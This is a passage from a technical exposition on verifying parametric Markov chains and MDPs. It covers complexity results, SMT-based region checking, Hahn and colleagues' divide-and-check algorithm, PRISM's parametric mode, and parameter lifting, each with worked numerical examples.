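If the probability is monotone in each parameter, its extremes over the box are at corners. But testing for monotonicity is co-ETR-complete too, as *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* recalls. To see why, take two states $i$ and $j$ with solution functions $g_i$ and $g_j$, and add a new initial state that moves to $j$ with probability $x$ and to $i$ with probability $1-x$, where $x$ is a new parameter. The new state reaches the goal with probability $g_i+x(g_j-g_i)$. This is non-decreasing in $x$ exactly when $g_j\ge g_i$ everywhere. If $i$ reaches the goal with constant probability $\lambda$, checking this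 inequality is region verification for "at least $\lambda$".

### Strict thresholds

For strict thresholds ("above" or "below"), Junges and colleagues proved only that the problem is NP-hard for pMCs and left its exact complexity class open. Their reduction for non-strict thresholds relies on polynomials that may touch zero at a single point. A strict inequality cannot isolate such a point, because if it holds at one valuation in the cube, it also holds at infinitely many nearby valuations.

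A lemma in *Minimising the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Kiefer and Tang, 2024) closes the gap by replacing the equation with a strict inequality. Let $q$ be a sum of squares, as above. If $q$ has no zero in the unit ball, it stays above $2^{-2^k}$ there, for some $k$ small enough to be the number of variables in the translation. So $q(x)=0$ has a solution in the ball exactly when the strict inequality $q(x)<2^{-2^k}$ does. The number $2^{-2^k}$ is too long to write out, but $k$ extra variables can produce it by repeated squaring.

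After further rewriting, each polynomial is a sum of products with non-negative coefficients, and each product has six factors of the form $x_i$ or $1-x_i$. Kiefer and Tang prove that deciding whether such a polynomial exceeds a given number somewhere in the unit cube is ETR-complete. They use this result to compare two decision processes, but it also applies to pMCs, because dividing the coefficients by their sum gives the solution function of a loop-free pMC. Strict feasibility is therefore ETR-complete too. Swapping the goal and failure states gives the same result when the probability must be below the threshold instead of above it.

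### Thresholds of zero and one

In a graph-preserving region, if the probability of reaching the goal is 0 or 1 at one valuation, it is the same at every valuation. For the simple transitions $x$ and $1-x$, one can therefore set every parameter to 1/2 and run an ordinary graph search. This also works for checking whether some valuation gives a probability above 0 when the region includes valuations that remove transitions, because removing transitions never makes an unreachable goal reachable.

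The other cases, "exactly 0", "exactly 1" and "below 1", are NP-complete if parameters may take the values 0 and 1. The certificate specifies whether each parameter is 0, 1 or in between. The hardness proof for "exactly 1" encodes a yes-or-no choice by forcing a parameter to be 0 or 1. The chain moves to a state "true" with probability $x$ and to a state "false" with probability $1-x$. It continues from "true" with probability $x$ and from "false" with probability $1-x$, and otherwise fails. The probability that it continues is therefore $x^2+(1-x)^2$, which is 1 only at $x=0$ and $x=1$. Further states check whether these choices satisfy a given logical formula.

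### A fixed number of parameters

Feasibility is much easier to decide when there are few parameters. *Optimal Curve Straightening is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2019) gives the running time of Renegar's algorithm, the fastest known for ETR, as $(nd)^{O(N)}$ for $n$ comparisons between polynomials of degree at most $d$ in $N$ variables. Because $N$ is in the exponent, using one variable per state makes the bound exponential in the size of the chain. But if the number of parameters is fixed, one can compute the solution function in polynomial time and keep only the parameters as variables, so feasibility for pMCs can be solved in polynomial time. Junges and colleagues credit this result partly to Hutschenreiter and colleagues.

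For pMDPs the same argument gives only membership in NP. If some policy has to meet the threshold, the certificate is that policy, and fixing it leaves a pMC. If all policies have to meet it, the certificate is a policy that is worst at the valuation sought, and the check adds inequalities in the parameters alone to ensure that no other action is worse. The table summarises the feasibility results for transition probabilities that are constants, $x$ or $1-x$.

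| Model and threshold | Any number of parameters | Fixed number |
|---|---|---|
| pMC, strict or non-strict | ETR-complete | polynomial time |
| pMC, above 0 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| pMC, exactly 0, exactly 1 or below 1 | NP-complete, but polynomial time if graph-preserving | polynomial time |
| pMDP, some policy meets the threshold | ETR-complete | in NP |
| pMDP, all policies meet the threshold | ETR-complete | in NP |

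The exact complexity of the last two entries in the right-hand column still appears to be open. Junges and colleagues singled out the lack of a lower bound, even for one parameter, as the most interesting gap, and Jansen and colleagues still listed the problem as open in 2022. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) relies on the same NP bound and places the problem of proving a threshold for all valuations and all memory-bounded strategies in both NP and co-NP. If that is right, feasibility with some policy is very unlikely to be NP-complete, because that would make NP and co-NP equal, but no polynomial-time algorithm would be known yet.

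### Why interval chains are easier

This hardness does not affect interval Markov chains. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, recalls that linear programming computes their extreme values in polynomial time. Because the states vary independently, finding the maximum only requires finding the smallest numbers $z_s$ such that $z_s$ is at least the average of the values at the successors of $s$ under every distribution allowed at $s$. The probabilities in these constraints are known bounds, so the constraints contain no products of unknowns.

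The problem is hard because the states are coupled through shared parameters. Letting each state have its own parameter values makes the problem easy but changes the answer. In the chain for $-2x^2y+y$, the probability of success is at most 3/8. If every state had its own $x$ and $y$, all four branches would succeed and the probability would be 7/8. In the three-step chain, the same relaxation raises the maximum from 0.175 to $0.6\cdot0.7\cdot0.7=0.294$.

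### Checking a box with an SMT solver

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for values that satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic. Several solvers, including Z3, MathSAT and SMT-RAT, accept polynomial constraints over the reals. To test whether a box is accepting, one uses such a solver to search for a valuation in the box that violates the specification. If the solver proves that there is none, the box is accepting. If it finds one, a second query searches the box for a valuation that satisfies the specification, and if there is none, the box is rejecting.

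In the running example with "below 0.2", the first query is

$$0.3\le p\le0.6,\qquad 0.6\le q\le0.7,\qquad p(1-p)q\ge 0.2.$$

The query for a violation has no solution, so the box is accepting. For "below 0.15", both queries have solutions, for instance $(0.5,0.7)$ and $(0.3,0.6)$, so the box is mixed and must be split. For "strictly below 0.175", the solver finds the single violation at $(0.5,0.7)$. A complete solver gives a definite answer to each query if it has enough time.

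There are two ways to write the query. The first keeps a variable for each state, as in the translation to ETR above. Its constraints are short and of low degree, but a chain with 10,000 states needs about 10,000 variables. The second uses the solution function, which leaves only the parameters. If this function is a quotient $f/g$, the query multiplies by $g$ and takes account of its sign. For the looping chain and the threshold "at least 3/4", the denominator $1-xy$ is positive inside the unit square, so the condition

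$$\frac{x(1-y)}{1-xy}\ge\frac34\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad x(4-y)\ge 3.$$

The drawback is that $f$ and $g$ must be computed, and they can have exponentially many terms. *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* shows that both can always be represented by circuits, sequences of additions and multiplications, whose size is polynomial in the size of the pMC. But if the query uses a variable for each intermediate result, it again has many extra variables. Even a query with a short formula can be hard. In the chains built from Kiefer and Tang's polynomials, every term has just six factors, but deciding the inequality is still ETR-complete.

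The standard complete method for such queries is cylindrical algebraic decomposition. For example, with $q=0.7$ and the query "below 0.15", it finds the roots of $0.7\,p(1-p)=0.15$, which are $p\approx0.311$ and $p\approx0.689$. Only the first lies in $[0.3,0.6]$. The probability can cross the threshold only at a root, so testing one value on each side of 0.311 settles the whole interval. Testing a grid of points without knowing the roots would not rule out crossings between the points.

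If $q$ varies too, the roots move, so the method first finds the values of $q$ at which the pattern of roots changes. At $q=0.6$ the two roots meet at $p=0.5$, and at $q=0.625$ the larger one leaves the box through the edge $p=0.6$. The interval contains two roots between these values of $q$ and only one above 0.625, so a few test points in each range are enough. Each further variable requires another round, applied to the polynomials from the previous round. The number of pieces can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

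With one parameter, exact solving can outperform approximate methods, as it does on Herman's protocol with five processes. But Jansen and colleagues report that it does not scale beyond a few parameters in practice, even with the solution function. For anything beyond toy examples, Heck and colleagues consider parameter lifting the only viable way to verify a region.

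## The divide-and-check algorithm over hyperrectangles

A parameter space usually contains both valuations that satisfy the property and valuations that violate it, so checking the whole space as one box is rarely conclusive. Hahn and colleagues therefore repeatedly split the undecided boxes and check the smaller ones. They presented the algorithm at the NASA Formal Methods symposium in April 2011, and to their knowledge it was the first to handle PCTL on pMDPs. Their earlier method encoded each choice of action as additional parameters, so it could handle only a limited number of choices, and it did not extend to nested formulas.

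### The loop

The algorithm keeps a list of results and a set of unprocessed boxes, which at first contains only the whole parameter space. It measures volume relative to that space, so the space itself has volume 1. Given a tolerance $\varepsilon$, it repeats the following steps:

1. If the total volume of the unprocessed boxes is below $\varepsilon$, stop and return the results.
2. Otherwise, take a largest box out of the set and check it.
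3. If the check gives a definite answer, add the box and its answer to the results.
4. If it does not, split the box and put the parts back into the set.

When the loop stops, the coverage is above $1-\varepsilon$. The algorithm always takes a largest box, so it cannot keep splitting ever smaller pieces while leaving another part of the space unprocessed forever. In the general description, a split halves every side, producing $2^n$ parts for $n$ parameters, but the implementation halves only one longest side.

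The running example is $p(1-p)q$ on $[0.3,0.6]\times[0.6,0.7]$, with the requirement "below 0.15". The whole box, its two halves and its four quarters are all mixed. Of the eight boxes in the next round, the three with $p\ge 0.375$ and $q\ge 0.65$ are rejecting. The first accepting box, $[0.3,0.3375]\times[0.6,0.65]$, appears one round later. By the end of that round, the loop has made 25 checks and decided about 44% of the area.

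### Deciding one box of a pMDP

The check compares a solution function with the threshold. A pMC has only one such function, but a pMDP has one for each policy, so the check must first determine which policy's function to use. PCTL uses the demonic reading, so "below $\lambda$" is checked for the policy with the highest probability and "at least $\lambda$" for the policy with the lowest. The two cases are nearly symmetric, and the description below considers the policy with the highest probability.

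The check starts by substituting the valuation at the centre of the box, which gives an ordinary MDP. A standard algorithm finds its optimal policy $\sigma$. Fixing $\sigma$ in the original pMDP gives a pMC, and state elimination then gives a solution function $V_\sigma(s)$ for every state $s$. These functions give the value of $\sigma$ throughout the box, but so far we only know that $\sigma$ is optimal at the centre.

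To extend this to the whole box, the algorithm considers a single deviation: take some action $\alpha$ now and follow $\sigma$ afterwards. No such deviation may help, so the inequality

$$\sum_{s'}\mathcal{P}(s,\alpha,s')\,V_\sigma(s')\ \le\ V_\sigma(s)$$

must hold for every state $s$, every action $\alpha$ available there and every valuation in the box. If no single deviation helps at a valuation, no combination of deviations helps either, so $\sigma$ is optimal there. This avoids listing all the policies, because the number of inequalities is only the number of state-action pairs.

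The cloud service from the section on formulas shows how this works. It admits a request with probability $p$ and then either repairs the fault locally or migrates the request. Suppose that recovery must have probability below 0.9 under every policy, and take the box $[0.6,0.8]\times[0.5,0.7]$ for $(p,q)$. At the centre, $(0.7,0.6)$, repair is better. Under repair, the decision state $s_1$ and the initial state $s_0$ have the solution functions

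$$V(s_1)=\frac{q}{1-p^2(1-q)},\qquad V(s_0)=p\,V(s_1).$$

The only possible deviation is to migrate in $s_1$. It succeeds with probability $p(1-q)$ and returns to the start with probability $q(1-p)$, so the inequality is $p(1-q)+q(1-p)V(s_0)\le V(s_1)$. Clearing the denominator turns this into

$$p(1-q)\bigl(1-p^2(1-q)\bigr)\ \le\ q\bigl(1-pq(1-p)\bigr).$$

In this box, the left side is at most 0.272 and the right side is at least 0.44, so repair is optimal throughout. Its solution function $V(s_0)$ ranges from 0.366 to 0.693, which meets the threshold everywhere in the box, so the box is accepting.

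For minimum probabilities the inequality is reversed, and satisfying it does not guarantee that a policy is optimal. Suppose a state has one action that leads straight to the target and another that stays put forever. A policy that picks the first action reaches the target with probability 1, so the inequality for the second is $1\le 1$, which holds even though staying put gives probability 0. Starting from a policy that is optimal at the centre avoids this problem, because the states whose minimum is 0 are the same throughout a graph-preserving box, and the policy already gives them 0.

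Hahn and colleagues check the inequalities with a decision procedure, such as an SMT solver. The procedure may return "true" only if the inequality holds at every valuation in the box. A result of "false" can mean either that the inequality fails somewhere in the box or that the procedure reached no conclusion, so failing the test for "accepting" does not show that a box is rejecting. Showing that requires a second test, with the opposite inequality. For rewards, the published pseudocode includes only the first test, presumably by oversight.

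### Nested formulas, deadlines and rewards

A nested PCTL formula in the 2011 paper requires that, with probability above 0.99, the next state is one from which the expected reward before reaching an $a$-state is below 5. The algorithm first decides the inner formula for every state over the whole box, and the states that satisfy it become the targets of the outer formula. If some state satisfies the inner formula in only part of the box, the outer formula has different targets at different valuations. The algorithm then splits the box because no single solution function covers it.

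For this reason, the check succeeds only if every state has a definite answer. This is stricter than necessary for the outermost formula, where only the initial state matters. If the cloud service's threshold is 0.7 instead of 0.9, the initial state meets it throughout the example box. But $V(s_1)$ ranges from 0.610 to 0.866, so the algorithm as published would split the box anyway. The algorithm also treats a conjunction as undecided if either part is undecided, even when the other part is false everywhere.

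With a deadline of $n$ steps, the algorithm again finds an optimal policy at the centre of the box, but the policy may now depend on the number of steps left. The algorithm then works backwards from the deadline, where the value is 1 at targets and 0 elsewhere. For each additional step, it multiplies the current values by the transition matrix of the policy's actions for that step and checks that no other action would be better anywhere in the box. This takes up to $n$ times as many inequalities as the version without a deadline.

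For expected rewards, the inequality has one additional term, the immediate reward of the action. This reward may be a formula in the parameters, as long as it is never negative.

### Termination and correctness

Hahn and colleagues prove that the algorithm terminates if, for some $m$, dividing each side of the parameter space into $m$ equal parts gives boxes that meet two conditions. The boxes on which the specification has a constant truth value must have a total volume above $1-\varepsilon$, and the decision procedure must be able to settle every inequality that arises on those boxes.

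With a complete solver and a graph-preserving parameter space, this should always hold. The valuations where the probability equals the threshold, or where two different policies tie, are the zeros of finitely many polynomials. If such a polynomial is not zero everywhere, its zeros have no volume, so a fine enough grid covers them with boxes of arbitrarily small total volume. However, the solver may be incomplete or too slow, and the lemma gives no bound on the number of splits or the running time.

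By a separate correctness lemma, if the decision procedure is exact, the answer reported for a decided box holds at every valuation in it where no transition vanishes. This does not depend on termination, so a user who interrupts the program can still rely on the boxes decided so far. The lemma does not cover undecided boxes or valuations where a transition vanishes. Covering those valuations requires treating each combination of vanished transitions separately, with the exponential increase in computation described earlier.

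### The shared-coin experiment

The experiment used a protocol by Aspnes and Herlihy in which $N$ processes produce a common random bit. They share a counter that starts at 0. Process $i$ repeatedly lowers it by one with probability $p_i$ or raises it by one with probability $1-p_i$. For a constant $K$, a process stops and votes 1 when it reads a value of at most $-KN$, or votes 2 when it reads a value of at least $KN$. In the original model every $p_i$ is 1/2, but here they are parameters. The model does not fix the order in which the processes access the counter, so a policy is a schedule of these accesses.

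With two processes, the first requirement was that both vote 2 with probability at least $(K-1)/(2K)$ (1/4 for $K=2$) under every schedule. The second was that the expected number of steps until both have voted exceeds 25. The tolerance was 0.05. The "minimum" rows give the time in seconds to compute the minimal values as functions of the parameters, and the "verdict" rows also include the time to compare these values with the threshold. A dash means the run did not finish within 90 minutes.

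| $K$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 272 | 400 | 528 | 656 | 784 | 912 |
| Probability, minimum | 4.7 | 13.7 | 31.7 | 65.5 | 123.4 | 272.6 |
| Probability, verdict | 22.8 | 56.7 | 116.1 | 215.2 | 374.6 | 657.4 |
| Reward, minimum | 287.8 | 4,610.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Reward, verdict | 944.7 | – | – | – | – | – |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of states grows by a factor of 3.4 and the time to reach a verdict on the probability grows by a factor of 29. Rewards take longer partly because the tool cannot use weak bisimulation for them, which can merge more equivalent states than its other method. Rewards also involve more policies. For $K=2$, the parameter range shown in the paper needs two optimal policies for the probability but eight for the reward.

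Hahn and colleagues first tried exact solvers, but these did not finish a single box within several minutes. They switched to a procedure that evaluates each inequality at the corners of the box and at some random points inside, and accepts the inequality if it holds at all of these points. The times in the table are for this procedure. The correctness lemma requires an exact procedure, so the results in the table have no formal guarantee.

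Such a test can miss a violation, as it did with the nine valuations tested for "below 0.174" in the running example. All four corners of that box satisfy the requirement and only about 0.7% of its area violates it, so five random points would all fall outside the violating region about 97% of the time. The procedure would then declare the whole box accepting.

### Where the optimal policy changes

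In the plot for the first requirement, a chain of undecided boxes runs along the diagonal $p_1=p_2$, where the worst-case policy changes. The threshold is not the cause, since some of these boxes lie deep inside the accepting area and others deep inside the rejecting area. One policy is worst when $p_1<p_2$ and another when $p_1>p_2$. A box with the diagonal running through its interior contains valuations of both kinds, so the policy that is optimal at its centre violates the optimality inequalities elsewhere in the box. Splitting does not help, because the diagonal always passes through some of the parts. For the reward requirement, the policy changes along four lines instead of one.

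The cloud service has the same problem. With $p$ in $[0.2,0.9]$ and $q$ in $[0.2,0.8]$, Chi and colleagues find that the highest recovery probability is about 0.859, so "below 0.9" holds everywhere. In the box $[0.6,0.8]\times[0.3,0.4]$, no policy exceeds 0.52. Repair is slightly better than migration at the centre (0.360 against 0.344), but migration is better at the corner $(0.8,0.3)$ (0.471 against 0.435). The algorithm splits this box although both policies are far below the 0.9 threshold.

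The loop can still stop, because the total area of these boxes shrinks. On a grid of $m\times m$ equal squares, the diagonal crosses the interior of only $m$ squares, or $1/m$ of them. With 16 squares to a side, the undecided boxes on the diagonal cover 6.25% of the area, and with 32 they cover 3.1%. But doubling the squares per side also doubles the number of undecided boxes, and each split requires new policies, functions and inequalities. With $n$ parameters, a surface on which the policy changes crosses roughly $m^{n-1}$ boxes, so the computation quickly becomes impractical. Parameter lifting, the subject of the next section, avoids this by not requiring one policy to be optimal throughout the box.

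### PRISM's parametric mode

The model checker PRISM reimplements these techniques. According to its *Parametric Model Checking* documentation, the user specifies the parameters and their ranges, and PRISM returns a list of boxes, each with a rational function or a truth value. By default, PRISM splits a box along its longest side, merges neighbouring boxes with the same result, and may leave up to 5% of the parameter space undecided. For pMDPs, it supports reachability and expected rewards without a deadline, which is less than the 2011 algorithm covers.

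PRISM's documentation calls the results exact, meaning that the computation makes no rounding errors. But PRISM tests truth values only at the edges of a box and at random points (five by default). For pMDPs this also affects the functions, because PRISM uses the same test to decide whether a policy stays optimal throughout a box. If the user gives no range, PRISM uses $[0,1]$, even though the correctness lemma excludes valuations where transitions vanish, as those labelled $x$ or $1-x$ do at the endpoints.

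PRISM does give wrong answers in practice. In *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models: Faster Than Ever*, Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016) ran 30 configurations of PRISM on each of 24 test cases, with a coverage target of 95% and a limit of one hour. In eight cases, the fastest configuration gave an incorrect answer. PRISM finished in time with a correct answer, under any configuration, in only two cases: the shared coin with 272 states, in 31 seconds, and a model of the Crowds protocol with 104,512 states, in 2,038 seconds. Parameter lifting took under a second for the first and 6 seconds for the second. An exact solver would remove PRISM's errors but make it even slower.

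Other methods build on this output. *Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2017), for instance, runs PRISM to find the boxes where a property holds before using data about the real system. Any error in the boxes carries over to the later steps.

### Maps of optimal policies

The algorithm also produces a map of where each policy is optimal, since it proves one policy optimal on each box it decides. An operator could, for example, use the map to see how far conditions can change before a different policy becomes better.

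Two years earlier, André and Fribourg (2009), in *An Inverse Method for Policy-Iteration Based Algorithms*, had computed the region around a given valuation in which the policy optimal at that valuation stays optimal. Their parameters are costs, and the transition probabilities are fixed. One example is a journey from Paris to Bologna. A high-speed train takes 7 hours to Milan, but with probability 1/5 a strike cancels it and the traveller waits 7 hours for the next one, which faces the same risk. From Milan, another train takes 1 hour. The alternative is a night train that takes 11 hours and always runs. The high-speed route is better because it takes $\tfrac54\cdot 7+1=9.75$ hours on average.

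If the three travel times are parameters $t_1$ (Paris to Milan, and also the wait after a strike), $t_2$ (the night train) and $t_3$ (Milan to Bologna), the high-speed route stays optimal exactly when

$$t_2\ \ge\ \tfrac54\,t_1+t_3.$$

With $t_1=7$ and $t_2=11$, the train from Milan may take up to 2 hours and 15 minutes. This is the same single-deviation inequality that Hahn and colleagues use, but here it is linear in the parameters, so it describes the whole region without a search over boxes. If the probabilities are also unknown, the inequalities become polynomial and the regions can have curved boundaries. Hahn and colleagues instead test the inequalities on boxes and choose a new policy for each box.

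Chi and colleagues draw such a map statistically by fitting a polynomial to sampled values of the difference between the cloud service's two policies, with an error margin of 0.029. Repair is better where the polynomial is above 0.029, and migration is better where it is below $-0.029$. Between these values, the sign of the difference is unresolved. At $(0.7,0.4)$, for example, the polynomial gives about 0.102, while the true difference is 0.076. The map's statistical guarantee is weaker than a proof for each box, but the method requires no exact solver.

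A more direct approach is to enumerate all the policies. *SEA-PARAM* (Arming, Bartocci and Sokolova, 2017) does this for policies that neither randomise nor remember the past, and computes a solution function for each. It calls a policy dominant if it is at least as good as every other at every valuation, so that one policy is enough for the whole map. The test models describe a robot that crosses a grid and may slip to the left or right of its intended direction. On a 2×2 grid, a dominant policy exists under one rule for slipping at the walls but not under another. The 3×3 grids have at most 864 policies, and computing the functions takes at most 14 seconds. A 4×4 grid with one parameter has 4,478,976 policies, which give 2,010,270 different functions. Computing them took about 25 hours on a 40-core machine.

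A map with thousands of policies is also hard to use, so *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) divides the possible models into only $k$ parts, with one policy for each. It does this to minimise the worst-case regret, the largest shortfall from what the best policy for the actual model would achieve. Choosing the best division into $k$ parts gives the same worst-case regret as choosing the best set of $k$ policies and then using whichever suits the actual model best.

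## Bounding the probability over a whole box

The divide-and-check algorithm needs one policy that is optimal throughout a box, but bounds on the probability are often enough to settle the question. For example, if the probability stays between 0.2 and 0.5 throughout a box, then "below 0.9" holds there, regardless of which policy is optimal at each valuation. Parameter lifting computes such bounds. Quatmann and colleagues introduced it in 2016, in the paper that compared it with PRISM. The method allows each state to have its own parameter values from the box, which turns the parametric chain into an ordinary MDP. Standard algorithms then find the MDP's largest and smallest probabilities. Using separate values for each state comes from earlier work on continuous-time models of biochemical reactions.

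### From a parametric chain to an MDP

The first step, called relaxation, gives each state its own copy of every parameter that occurs there. In the running example, $p$ occurs at $s_0$ and $s_1$, so it becomes $p^{s_0}$ and $p^{s_1}$, while $q$ becomes $q^{s_2}$. Each copy keeps the original interval, so the box $[0.3,0.6]\times[0.6,0.7]$ becomes the three-dimensional box $[0.3,0.6]\times[0.3,0.6]\times[0.6,0.7]$. The solution function becomes $p^{s_0}(1-p^{s_1})\,q^{s_2}$.

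The second step, called substitution, removes the parameters. At each state, it replaces the parametric transitions with a choice of actions, one for each way of setting the state's parameters to the ends of their intervals. A state with $k$ parameters gets $2^k$ actions. In the example, each state has one parameter and therefore two actions. They move the chain one step closer to the goal with these probabilities:

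| State | Parameter at its lower end | Parameter at its upper end |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| $s_1$ | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| $s_2$ | 0.6 | 0.7 |

This MDP has $2^3=8$ deterministic policies. The best one reaches the goal with probability $0.6\cdot0.7\cdot0.7=0.294$ and the worst with probability $0.3\cdot0.4\cdot0.6=0.072$. Every valuation in the box therefore gives a probability between 0.072 and 0.294. The true range is narrower, from 0.126 to 0.175.

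For the property "below $\lambda$", the box is accepting if the upper bound is below $\lambda$ and rejecting if the lower bound is at least $\lambda$. Otherwise it stays undecided. In the example, lifting proves "below 0.3" but fails to prove "below 0.2", which is also true.

The gap comes from the shared parameter. The maximising policy sets $p$ to 0.6 at $s_0$ and to 0.3 at $s_1$, and the minimising policy does the reverse, but a single valuation must give $p$ the same value at both states. The parameter $q$ causes no error, because it occurs at only one state. Splitting an undecided box can help, because the two values of $p$ cannot differ as much in a smaller box. For example, if $p$ ranges over $[0.3,0.4]$, the upper bound falls to $0.4\cdot0.7\cdot0.7=0.196$, which proves that the probability is below 0.2 throughout that part.

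### Why the bounds are safe

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the pMC, $R$ the box, $\mathrm{rel}(\mathcal{D})$ and $\mathrm{rel}(R)$ their relaxed versions, and $\mathcal{M}_R$ the MDP. For the maximum, the argument is

$$\max_{v\in R}\Pr(\mathcal{D}[v])\ \le\ \max_{w\in\mathrm{rel}(R)}\Pr(\mathrm{rel}(\mathcal{D})[w])\ =\ \max_{\sigma}\Pr(\mathcal{M}_R^{\sigma}).$$

The inequality holds because every valuation in $R$ corresponds to a point in the enlarged box where all copies of each parameter have the same value. The maximum over the enlarged box therefore cannot be smaller than the maximum over $R$.

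The equality says that some corner of the enlarged box attains the maximum. To see why, fix every copy except one, $t$, which occurs only at state $s$. For each successor $s'$ of $s$, let $a_{s'}$ be the probability of reaching the target from $s'$ without passing through $s$, and $b_{s'}$ the probability of returning to $s$ before reaching the target. Both are constants, because $t$ has no effect until the chain is back in $s$. The probability $x$ of reaching the target from $s$ then satisfies

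$$x=\sum_{s'}\mathcal{P}(s,s')\,(a_{s'}+b_{s'}\,x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{\sum_{s'}\mathcal{P}(s,s')\,a_{s'}}{1-\sum_{s'}\mathcal{P}(s,s')\,b_{s'}}.$$

If the transition probabilities are linear in $t$, this is a quotient of the form $(\alpha t+\beta)/(\gamma t+\delta)$. Its derivative is $(\alpha\delta-\beta\gamma)/(\gamma t+\delta)^2$, whose sign never changes, so $x$ is monotone in $t$ and attains its maximum at an endpoint of the interval. Raising $x$ never lowers the probability at the initial state, since the rest of the chain does not depend on $t$. One can therefore move the copies to endpoints one at a time, without lowering the probability, until all of them are at a corner. Each corner corresponds to one deterministic policy of the MDP. The proof for the minimum is the same with the directions reversed.

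An MDP policy may randomise or choose a different action on each visit to a state, but by the classical result this cannot raise the maximum or lower the minimum. The bounds therefore also cover a system whose parameters drift during a run, as long as they stay inside the box. A solution function covers only systems whose parameters stay constant during a run.

If each parameter occurs at only one state, relaxation changes nothing, so the bounds are exact. The earlier looping chain, where the probability is $x(1-y)/(1-xy)$, is an example. For $x$ in $[0.5,0.8]$ and $y$ in $[0.2,0.5]$, lifting gives the true range, from $1/3$ to about 0.762.

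Quatmann and colleagues use a chain in which the parameter $y$ occurs at two states. From $s_0$, the chain moves to $s_1$ with probability $x$ and otherwise to $s_2$. From $s_1$, it moves to $s_2$ with probability $y$ and otherwise reaches the goal. From $s_2$, it moves to $s_1$ with probability $y$ and otherwise fails. Reaching the goal is more likely when $y$ is low at $s_1$ and high at $s_2$. On the box $[0.1,0.8]\times[0.4,0.7]$, the maximising policy therefore chooses 0.4 at $s_1$ and 0.7 at $s_2$, which gives an upper bound of $47/60\approx0.783$. This proves that the probability of reaching the goal is at most 0.8 throughout the box. The solution function is $(x+(1-x)y)/(1+y)$, and its maximum over the box is about 0.629, at $x=0.8$ and $y=0.4$.

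### What the method requires

The region must be a box, so that the ends of one parameter's interval do not depend on the other parameters, and the intervals must be closed, so that their ends belong to the region. The box must also be well-defined, so that each action's transition probabilities form a distribution, and graph-preserving, because the probability could jump where a transition vanishes.

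The transition probabilities must also satisfy a condition that Junges and colleagues call local monotonicity. At each state, the probabilities must be quotients with a common denominator, and no term in a numerator or in the denominator may contain a parameter with an exponent above one. The pair $pq$ and $1-pq$ qualifies, as does the pair $p/(p+q)$ and $q/(p+q)$, which describes a race between two events with rates $p$ and $q$. The 2016 version allowed only polynomials. The condition applies to individual transitions, so the solution function may still have a high degree.

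For example, suppose a chain takes the first two steps of the running example at once, with probability $p(1-p)$. On $[0.3,0.6]$, this expression is 0.21 at $p=0.3$ and 0.24 at $p=0.6$, but 0.25 at $p=0.5$. Using only the endpoints would give an upper bound of $0.24\cdot0.7=0.168$ for the whole chain, which is below the true maximum of 0.175. The method would then wrongly accept the box as satisfying "below 0.17".

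Expected rewards can be bounded in the same way if the model reaches the target with probability 1 under every valuation. Each action then fixes the reward as well as the transition probabilities. For example, suppose a sender retries until the packet arrives, and each attempt has reward 1. If an attempt succeeds with probability $x$ in $[0.5,0.8]$, the two actions give expected rewards of 2 and 1.25. These bounds are exact because the expected reward is $1/x$.

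### Models that already contain choices

A pMDP involves both a policy's choice of actions and a choice of parameter values. Quatmann and colleagues separate the two by adding an intermediate state $\langle s,\alpha\rangle$ for each action $\alpha$ available at a state $s$. At $s$, one player selects $\alpha$. At $\langle s,\alpha\rangle$, a second player, who knows $\alpha$, sets each parameter in that action's probabilities to one end of its interval, and the next state is drawn from the resulting distribution. This is a two-player stochastic game, an MDP in which two players control different states.

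In the demonic reading, a box is accepting for "below $\lambda$" if the probability is below $\lambda$ for every policy and every valuation in the box. Both players then maximize the probability, so one player can make all the choices, and the game is again an MDP.

For the cloud service, the 2011 algorithm has to split the box $[0.6,0.8]\times[0.3,0.4]$ for $(p,q)$, although "below 0.9" holds throughout. In the lifted MDP, the state that admits requests has two actions. The state that chooses between repair and migration has eight, one for each option at each of four corners. The maximum probability is 0.519, which proves "below 0.9" in one check, without splitting the box. The policy that attains this maximum chooses repair and uses $p=0.8$ at both states and $q=0.4$, so the bound is exact here.

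The game includes every policy, so none has to be fixed in advance. The solver finds the policy and the parameter choices together, and only the resulting probability is compared with the threshold.

The players have opposite aims in the angelic reading, where some policy has to meet the threshold at each valuation, and also when proving that a box is rejecting in the demonic reading. For a lower bound on the best achievable probability, the policy's player maximises and the parameter player minimises:

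$$\min_{v\in R}\max_{\sigma}\Pr(\mathcal{M}[v]^{\sigma})\ \ge\ \max_{\sigma}\min_{v\in R}\Pr(\mathcal{M}[v]^{\sigma})\ \ge\ \text{value of the game}.$$

For the cloud service, the game gives a lower bound of 0.241 on the recovery probability over the same box, so the box is rejecting for "below 0.2". The true minimum of the best achievable probability is about 0.262.

Each inequality can lose precision. In the first, the same policy must be used for the whole box, whereas the specification lets the policy depend on the valuation. In the second, the parameter player may choose different values at different states.

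The earlier example of a sender who commits to one of two channels shows how large the first loss can be. Channel A delivers with probability $x$ and channel B with probability $1-x^2$, where $x$ ranges over $[0.1,0.9]$. If the sender takes A, the parameter player sets $x=0.1$, which gives a probability of 0.1. If the sender takes B, the parameter player sets $x=0.9$, which gives 0.19. The value of the game is therefore 0.19, although at every valuation one of the channels delivers with probability at least 0.618. Splitting the box at $x=0.6$ is enough to prove a lower bound of 0.6, because B delivers with probability at least 0.64 on $[0.1,0.6]$ and A delivers with probability at least 0.6 on $[0.6,0.9]$.

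### How much faster it was

The 2016 comparison used 12 pMCs and 12 pMDPs, and PRISM solved only two of these 24 cases. Each parameter ranged from $10^{-5}$ to $1-10^{-5}$. Parameter lifting, running on a single processor core, reached the 95% coverage target within the hour in 21 cases. For lifting, the table shows the better of two configurations, one of which first merges equivalent states. The PRISM column gives the fastest correct run, and a dash means no configuration gave a correct answer in time.

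| Model | Parameters | States | Boxes checked | Lifting (s) | PRISM (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
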